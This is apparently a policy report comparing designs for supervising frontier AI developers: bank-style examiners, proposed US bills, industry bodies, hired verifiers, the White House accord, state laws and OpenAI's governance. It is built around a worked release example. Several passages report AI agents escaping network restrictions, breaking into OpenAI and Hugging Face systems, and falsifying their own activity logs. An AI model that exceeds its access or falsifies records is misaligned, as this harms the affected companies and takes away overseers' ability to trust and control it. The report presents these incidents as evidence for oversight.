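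The team now sends the board a written finding that managers intend to release the model without knowing why it exceeds its instructions, and that they stand to gain from the release. The Federal Reserve calls its mildest finding of this kind a "matter requiring attention". The finding alone does the company little harm, but managers must now estimate the chance that a hold will follow.

The finding comes with a deadline. A bank usually keeps operating while it fixes a problem. Matters requiring attention that the New York Fed issued from January 2011 and closed by November 2014 had stayed open for 1.4 years on average. At that pace, an AI developer would have replaced the model before the supervisor closed the finding. The deadline therefore has to be the model's release, so that the company must find the cause or restrict the model first.

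That condition may lead managers to find an option that costs less than waiting. Suppose a version limited to short tasks would earn 70 percent of the usual profit and remove the added risk. Releasing it immediately would bring in $0.42 billion over the month, compared with $0.1 billion from the full version after subtracting the expected loss. A company that cared only about profit would choose the restricted version if it thought of it, but managers focused on their original launch may not have looked for alternatives.

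In this case they insist on the full release, and the head of the supervisory team takes the matter to the board. The directors' duty of care already requires them to learn the material facts, which now include a written warning. The directors could still vote to release, but after an accident the minutes would show that they knew about the warning. Directors who prefer to wait can also argue that a hold would cost shareholders money. The supervisor sees the commercial case for speed most fully at this stage, because the board papers contain the revenue forecast and the rival's expected launch date.

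If the board votes to ship, the supervisor orders a hold, which binds the directors. The length of the hold also affects how companies behave at the earlier steps. If it lasts only the 30 days the tests need, the company loses nothing by resisting until the order comes, because it would have waited those days anyway.

A 60-day hold would cost the company 30 extra days, or $0.6 billion. If *q* is the chance of the order, the company does better to test voluntarily when

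0.6 × *q* > 0.1 × (1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above about 14 percent. The threshold was 8 percent when officials acted after the release, because the company then lost 60 days of sales. The supervisor would also need a reason for the second month, such as checking the new results or repairing the company's review process.

Banking cases rarely go this far. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued its largest firms about 1,340 matters requiring attention, 160 that demanded immediate action, and only 20 formal enforcement actions, which have legal force. These figures could mean that banks fixed most problems to avoid harsher action, or that supervisors were reluctant to escalate, as the Swiss supervisor may have been before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023.

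### Could a company hide the problem?

Financial firms bar employees from discussing work on personal email and messaging services so that supervisors can read what they write, but managers can still talk in person. Supervisors also rely on the company to sort and summarise information, because they cannot read all of it. In the example, the chief executive could have refused in person to allow the extra month of testing, and the head of safety could have kept quiet.

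The usual reply is that concealment is a poor strategy for a company that will deal with the same officials for years. Officials who suspect it can investigate more deeply and take up far more of the company's time. Wills adds that supervisors could reward openness with lighter oversight. A permanent team is harder to deceive than an annual inspector. Supervision therefore uncovers more than the alternatives, but that may not be enough. The argument from repeated dealings is also weakest for the most important decisions, because a manager who expects one launch to decide the race may accept years of bad relations with the supervisor.

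Sometimes the company itself doesn't understand the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The agents also falsified their own activity logs. A supervisor might have asked about the traffic earlier, but would have faced the same false records. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that a separate monitoring system, never the agent itself, record what an agent does.

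### Does responsibility move to the supervisor?

Managers under supervision may start to ask whether the supervisor will object instead of whether a model is safe. After an accident, they could point out that officials had seen the same test results and raised no concern.

The Federal Reserve tries to prevent this by leaving risk management to the bank and checking how well the bank does it. Anthropic takes a similar position on its embedded evaluators: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." This separation is harder to maintain after a deep check, because officials who have repeated the tests and set conditions for the release have helped to make the decision. Hill suspected that AI companies mainly wanted someone to look inside them and tell the public that all was well.

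Wills does not include this problem in his list of supervision's drawbacks. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a named person inside the company would be responsible for each important decision and a serious accident would trigger a public review. The reviewers would ask whether that person had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. This would keep the company answerable for its reasoning, but a court would still have to decide how much the supervisor's lack of objection should count in the company's defence.

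### Discretion and predictable law

Companies should be able to work out from the law what they may do, and officials should treat like cases alike. Wills concedes that supervision can strain both principles, because supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions and companies may not know how to comply. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore says governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

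These conditions help a government decide whether to grant discretion, but they do not control how officials use it. His summary of the argument relies on careful design and good hiring to control that. Banking has some more specific checks. A Federal Reserve committee approves the ratings of the largest firms and usually reviews them together to keep the standards consistent. US banking agencies have also confirmed that their supervisory guidance is not legally binding. But most supervisory findings are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether two banks with the same fault received the same treatment.

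Courts could provide a stronger check. Under a blueprint from ARI, a US advocacy group, the government would have to go through the courts to block or halt an AI system, so a judge could test the evidence before a hold took effect. But the company might release the system in the meantime unless the judge could quickly grant a temporary order.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then writing more specific rules as officials learn what works, so that the law becomes more predictable over time. They assume, among other things, that developers can handle uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

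Predictability matters for safety as well as fairness, because a developer that cannot tell what would trigger a hold has less reason to spend another month on tests.

### Is the cost justified?

The staff would cost little compared with what the companies they oversee earn. A 21-person team at $1 million per person would cost $21 million a year, about what the example developer earns in a day. The company's own employees would also have to spend time on meetings and requests. Hill warned that the expense of continuous supervision may strengthen large companies, which can afford it, and make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market.

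Needless delays could cost much more. In the example, a justified 30-day delay brings a net benefit of $4.4 billion, while a needless one costs $0.6 billion. The supervisor could therefore order seven needless delays for every justified one and still do more good than harm, not counting what customers lose by waiting.

That result depends on the assumed risk. Society breaks even if skipping the tests adds 0.012 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the added risk is smaller, even a delay for testing would cost more than it saved. Wills acknowledges that many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative. He proposes that supervisors first build expertise and an early warning system, then intervene more heavily if evidence of serious risk or wrongdoing emerges. This keeps the initial cost low, but it works only if officials recognise that evidence before the harm is done.

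## Which supervisory bodies have been proposed, and who would control and pay them?

In early December 2026 the United States had no supervisor for frontier AI. Members of Congress, company executives and researchers had proposed several. Some wanted government employees to do the checking, some wanted an industry-funded body, and others wanted private firms that developers hire. The proposals also differed in what the checkers could see, who could stop a release, and how far an outsider could change the way a company makes decisions.

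The federal government had already restricted AI models without a supervisory body in place. Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas judges that neither the developers nor the government thought this improvised approach was working.

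### A public agency

Three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control.

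The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, critics objected that the draft would override state rules. The July version of FRONTIER would still have barred states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements. Trahan's revision drops that restriction, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revision.

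The July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

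An order of that length could deter the developer in the release example, which gains $0.6 billion by skipping its tests and expects to lose $0.5 billion. Losing 45 days of sales would cost it another $0.9 billion, so an 11 percent chance of a provisional order would be enough to make it wait. But officials might not be able to issue one, because skipping the tests raised the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, and the company's lawyers could argue that such a risk is neither material nor imminent. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out the informal pressure of 2026 in those cases.

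The fines are a weak deterrent. Breaking the disclosure or auditing rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting the whole 30 days would cost the example developer at most $30 million, well below the $100 million needed to change its decision. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, half of what this company earns in a day. Criminal liability for wilful violations would probably deter its managers more.

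The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER, by contrast, lets a company sell a model until officials show that it is dangerous. The company in the example would have a strong reason under MONITOR to find out why its model exceeds its instructions, because it could not release the model without approval.

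The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier framework, warned that a requirement like licensing is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An agency that falls behind must either approve models it has barely examined or make careful and careless developers wait equally long, which removes the reward for careful testing.

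Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous ones. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

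The draft would let officials regulate more than single releases. They could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on pace that applied to every developer would weaken the main commercial argument against waiting, which is that a rival will pull ahead.

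Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators would probably arrive in September 2028, after several more generations of models had been released. The bill's sponsors also want states to remain free to go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

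ARI's court-based blueprint also relies on government examiners. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Other members of Congress have proposed very different government powers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Representative Ted Lieu's much narrower bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill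 switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would probably come after the company had decided to release the model, so only the threat of it could influence that decision.

A regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to a Cabinet secretary, and so to the president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the department's existing AI centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Companies also try to influence the design. Anthropic had been circulating a draft to lawmakers that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today.

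### An industry body under public control

Several proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. Brokers must belong to it and pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules. Thomas notes that Congress has used the same arrangement, known as a self-regulatory organisation, for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

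Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a supervisory body for AI on 14 July 2026. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

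A compulsory review of that length could change the outcome in the release example even if the reviewers found nothing. The developer could run its remaining tests while it waited without falling behind, because its rival would have to wait too. This works only if the company can keep correcting the model during the review. If each correction restarted the 30 days, managers would have a reason not to look for faults. In the voluntary phase, a rival could skip the review, so a company that waited could still fall behind.

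Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported on another that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. As Thomas describes it, an independent regulator modelled on FINRA would report to the SEC. He says Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right agency because, although it knows how to oversee such bodies, it lacks the technical skill and security-cleared facilities to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the overseeing agency from parts of the Commerce Department's AI centre.

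Thomas proposes the most detailed design. Any company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more calculations would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three seats, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. A majority of each group of governors would have to approve the candidate, and the agency could veto the appointment.

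The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten the budget, and anyone running foreign models on American computers would contribute too. Thomas would pay experts market rates, which he puts at roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. His main practical argument against a purely public regulator is that Congress has never let an agency pay such salaries and write rules quickly, though in theory it could.

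The organisation's examiners would audit how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, including those only for a company's own staff. The organisation could order extra testing or stricter monitoring for lesser faults. The agency would handle major violations, and could suspend a model already on sale or impose a large fine. A developer could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

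Thomas also wants each developer to name safety officers, who would form a committee across companies with direct access to the organisation's board. They might need a licence to sign off on required evaluations. The head of safety in the release example would then risk her licence by approving a model whose tests were unfinished. She could also report her objection to people outside the company without speaking to the press, and she would keep her licence if she lost her job.

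Thomas expects members of an industry body to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That is plausible when one company skimps on safety, but less so when every developer would gain from a looser rule, such as a shorter list of required tests. In Gan's model of the AI race, the common rule slowed developers considerably but protected only their own stakes. An industry body that served only its members could likewise slow development yet leave outsiders with more risk than they would accept.

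The independent governors are supposed to speak for those outsiders. But the industry governors could reject any candidate they expected to be strict, so the independent majority may include few people developers dislike. Under Thomas's proposal, the agency could also ask the organisation for a rule on a particular subject by a set date, and write its own if the response was inadequate. That threat probably protects the public better than two extra seats on the board, provided the agency has enough expertise to write a rule that works.

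Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organisation that examined every frontier model before release would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world and would attract foreign spies. They propose letting a small group of security-cleared officials contribute intelligence to the design of tests without writing the tests themselves.

### Checkers that developers hire

The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, and each developer in the largest tier would have to retain one. That tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Developers in the next tier down would need only a yearly audit of whether they complied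 with their own published safety framework.

The verifier for a very large developer would have a much broader task. It would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions were adequate, and it could demand unredacted records at any time. It could not stop anything itself, but if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

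Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. If a verifier used outdated tests, the government could withdraw its licence and developers could move to a better verifier.

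Critics reply that a developer would choose its own supervisor. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the business to a more lenient competitor.

The small number of developers makes this problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. A verifier that referred one of them to the Secretary might lose a fifth of its potential market, and the other four would see the referral. Competition among verifiers would reward accuracy only if developers wanted it, and a company in a hurry to release a model would prefer a quick approval. The Institute also suggests that, with so few labs, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new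 private industry.

The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against lenient verifiers. The July version would prohibit material misrepresentations in their reports, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. But a lenient opinion is hard to prove false when experts disagree about the risk. Verifiers' conflict of interest would shrink further if the Under Secretary assigned each verifier to a developer and paid it from a common levy, because a verifier would then not risk losing a client by being strict.

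Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work instead. The people who decide what "safe" means would take no money from AI companies. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Each developer now decides what evaluators may see, one release at a time. Under the proposal, companies would commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome result.

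Another solution is to require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer loses money when it is too lenient. Before agreeing to compensate the victims of a disaster, the insurer would want to see the developer's test results, and it could charge more for a rushed release. Insurers would then compete to judge risk accurately.

In the release example, the developer already expects to lose its whole value of $500 billion in a disaster, so insurance adds pressure only if it covers harm beyond that amount. Skipping the tests adds a 0.1 percent chance of a payout, and the added premium would have to exceed $0.1 billion to change the decision. A single company's policy would therefore have to cover more than $100 billion beyond the company's own assets, which is about four-fifths of the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina.

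A smaller policy could even make the company less careful. It would pay for losses that shareholders would otherwise have borne, and the premium would rise only if the insurer could tell that the company had skipped its tests. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate accidents than to the disasters that worry supporters of supervision. It also depends on courts holding developers responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework it reviewed included liability for severe harms only as a broad principle, without specifying how to turn it into a workable standard.

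### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement with four layers: an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical safety controls, and review by an independent committee of the board. The accord originally had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

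| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check that it is complying |

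These deadlines mostly cover setup. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. Each company hires its own auditor, as a developer would hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the Act, this arrangement includes no licensing agency and no duty to refer dangerous models to the government. For the board committee, the companies promised only to aim for a meeting.

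The accord could still influence a release. An auditor who found that the developer could not explain its model's behaviour might tell the board committee, whose members would then know what the chief executive knew. That depends on the contract. An auditor whom the company hired only to check that its technical controls existed might never ask why managers wanted to launch this month.

The pledges are voluntary, so the accord itself does not let officials penalize a company that breaks one. The administration can apply pressure in other ways, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed. Companies may therefore take the accord more seriously than its terms require, but they cannot predict which failures would provoke a response.

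### State laws and the California bills

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines frontier AI laws passed by only three US states, California, New York and Illinois. All three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the California law in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information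 about serious incidents.

New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a payments-industry publication. California allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount that made no difference to the developer in the release example.

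Incident reporting may also miss that developer's problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with an early federal draft, reports that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. They also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A model that exceeds its instructions in a test, without deceiving anyone or causing harm, might not be covered.

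Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first in any state to do so. Auditors could find that a company had ignored its own framework, but because the audits are yearly, they would probably find this months after the relevant release.

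California legislators proposed a much stronger regime on 7 December 2026. The package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Mowshowitz examines two of the bills in *RTFB* (2026) and supports both. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally co-sponsors those two bills.

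AB 1 would revise SB 53. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as the existing law with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower size threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The bill would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, as a catastrophic risk. Evaluators based inside a company could learn of a dispute over a launch in time to influence the outcome. Neither a published framework nor a yearly audit allows this.

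SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the government would adjust the limits over time. The cap on computing power resembles the common rule in Gan's model. Mowshowitz reports that the well-known AI commentator who writes as Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because he worries about using a share of computing power as the measure.

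Of all the provisions in these proposals, the spending minimum deals most directly with the balance between safety and profit. It would stop a company from cutting its safety budget to pay for a faster launch. But in the release example, the main cost was the $0.6 billion in profit the company would lose by waiting, not the money for testing. A larger safety budget would reduce that loss only if the extra staff could finish the tests sooner.

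Companies might also meet the minimum with work they would have done anyway. As Tsoy's model shows, business customers already pay for AI that makes fewer everyday mistakes. If a developer could count that work as safety spending, it could comply without spending more on preventing rare disasters. Officials would have to define what counts and look at the projects behind the total.

### Which designs would examine safety against profit?

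A checker can examine a company's documents, its models, or how its managers make decisions. The table compares what the main designs would check, who would do the checking, and who could stop a release. The FRONTIER entry follows the July version.

| Design | Checkers and who hires them | What they examine | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, hired by the developer | Framework, governance and precautions | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
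| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Models that need approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before release or internal use | Commerce Secretary |
| Thomas's design | Staff of a body funded by a levy | Models and company practices | The body, if a model fails its tests |
| Hassabis's proposal | An industry-funded body | Models | The body, once review is compulsory |
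| White House accord | An auditor that each company hires | Depends on the auditor's contract | Only the company |
| State laws in force | Officials; in Illinois also auditors from 2028 | Frameworks and incident reports | Only the company, in the ordinary case |

If the law forbids releasing a model that fails a test, the test can block a release without any study of the company's motives. But when results are open to interpretation, those motives can affect how the company reads them. In the release example, an examiner who saw only the test results would not know that the managers had preferred the lower estimate of the risk because their bonuses depended on the launch date.

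Nguyen and colleagues also give a technical reason for looking beyond the model. Tests become outdated quickly, and a system may change soon after it is certified. They recommend that a new body certify a company's processes and continuing monitoring instead of a single set of results.

The verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act and the examiners in Thomas's design would come closest to studying the conflict between safety and shareholder priorities. A FRONTIER verifier would assess governance and could demand unredacted records, including a product team's bonus plan or the revenue forecast in a board paper. Thomas's examiners would follow a model from training to use, with help from the safety officers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would mainly test models, but they would be well placed to hear about commercial pressure because they would work in the same building as the people under it.

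The FRONTIER Act also has a standard for comparing benefits with risks. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the example, a year of sales would bring in $7.3 billion of profit, and the expected harm from skipping the tests is $5 billion. A verifier who counted the profit as a benefit could therefore approve the early release, even though the company would gain only $0.6 billion from the month it saved, far less than the expected harm. The verifier would notice the problem only by asking whether another month of testing was worth the delay.

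Even a verifier that asked that question would have limited power over the company's governance. Bank examiners can force changes in a bank's management. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such power for verifiers, and Thomas's list of sanctions ranges from extra testing to fines and suspensions. If a verifier found that a bonus plan had encouraged managers to rush, it could criticise the plan in its assessment, but the board would decide whether to change it.

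## Can a company's own structure make its directors put safety first?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted rules that give certain people the power to put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns. These rules are supposed to stop investors' interests from deciding questions of safety. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls the people who hold this power mission guardians. OpenAI's guardians are directors of a nonprofit foundation, and two state attorneys general helped set their powers. Anthropic's are the trustees of a private trust, and the founders and employees can together overrule them.

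### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, because state law makes them responsible for protecting charities' assets and purposes. OpenAI changed its plan after both intervened (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must normally balance profit with other interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors.

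The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office lists OpenAI's promises in return for California not objecting to its restructuring. On safety and security issues, one clause replaces the directors' usual balancing duty with a duty to consider only the mission, and bars them from taking account of stockholders' financial interests or anyone else's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and considers this one the most important.

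The clause would change the calculation in the release example. A profit-seeking board would release the model early because the $0.6 billion of extra profit exceeds the $0.5 billion of expected losses. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore both figures, because the profit and losses fall to stockholders. They would instead compare the $5 billion of expected harm with what people would gain from having the model a month sooner. They could justify an early release only if customers valued that month at $5 billion more than they paid for it.

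OpenAI directors who wanted to launch a product could still make two arguments. They could treat the launch date as a commercial matter, since the agreement does not define a safety and security issue. They could also defend profit as a means to the mission, because revenue pays for research that serves it. Directors of an ordinary company can use similar reasoning to defend safety spending as a means to profit. The clause bars OpenAI's directors from considering stockholders' interests, but it does not clearly bar the second argument.

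The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, whatever the company's board decides and even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. In the example, the committee could order another month of testing before the launch simply because nobody knows why the model exceeds its instructions.

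The committee's chair must be a director of the foundation and may not sit on the company's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings and gets the information its members regularly receive, which would normally include revenue forecasts. He would therefore see much of the commercial pressure behind a launch if managers brought the decision to the board.

Most of the other overseers are less separate from the company. The agreement required only one more foundation director to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on putting the mission first, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The foundation can also use the company's staff and research for free. This gives the committee access to expertise, but from people whose careers depend on the company it is checking.

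### What the attorney general can see and do

The agreement already gives public officials a form of supervision over directors' priorities. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must agree an agenda with the office beforehand and give it timely information about operations and progress towards the mission.

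The California agreement provides much less supervision than the New York Fed gives large banks, which it oversees with dedicated teams and daily reports. The agreement guarantees six meetings a year but no right to read internal test results or interview the people who ran the tests. If the quarterly meetings with managers were evenly spaced, about two-thirds of release decisions that take 30 days would begin and end between those meetings.

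OpenAI must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to any of four things:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the foundation's rights over the company, including its sole right to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The company must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. These notice requirements all concern its structure, and the company does not have to give notice of a model launch, however dangerous the model might be.

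The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21-day notice, such as a takeover. California therefore can't charge OpenAI for hiring an engineer to examine a model.

The agreement also gives officials no power to halt a release or veto a structural change. They would have to take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent, and his office can still use its other legal powers to investigate and sue.

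At most public benefit corporations, only stockholders with a large enough holding can enforce the directors' balancing duty, but OpenAI's nonprofit origins give the public a representative. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

### The agreement's first year

One decision in the first year fits the mission-only rule. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, the company said in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Directors who ignored stockholders' interests might well have made the same decision.

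OpenAI's safety committee has the final say on whether the company releases new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). But Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and the company's explanation does not show whether the committee had to act. Political pressure may also have contributed.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's safeguards had failed badly. Hundreds of agents running on its experimental models took part in an attack of about two and a half days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it was testing and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control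 only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The attack happened before there was a release the committee could halt. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better monitoring of internal tests. But its power to intervene is of little use if it doesn't learn of the danger, and the company says it didn't know either. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Сизов wrote in September.

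*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement after a year, points to the company's shrinking safety staff. Just before the attack, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, the fourth safety team it had closed in roughly two years. The review adds that Not For Private Gain had questioned in November 2025 what a handful of part-time directors could realistically do. Closing a team leaves those directors with fewer people inside the company whose job is to warn them, though the team's work may have continued.

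OpenAI did meet the requirement for another separate director, about six weeks early, when the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. But only he and Kolter, out of 11 foundation directors, sit outside the company's board. The other nine must ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions but serve them on others. An outsider can't tell from a vote whether a director was thinking of safety or of stockholders. A supervisor with access to the minutes could at least check whether anyone raised the revenue forecast in a discussion of safety.

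Christiano joined the safety committee too. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

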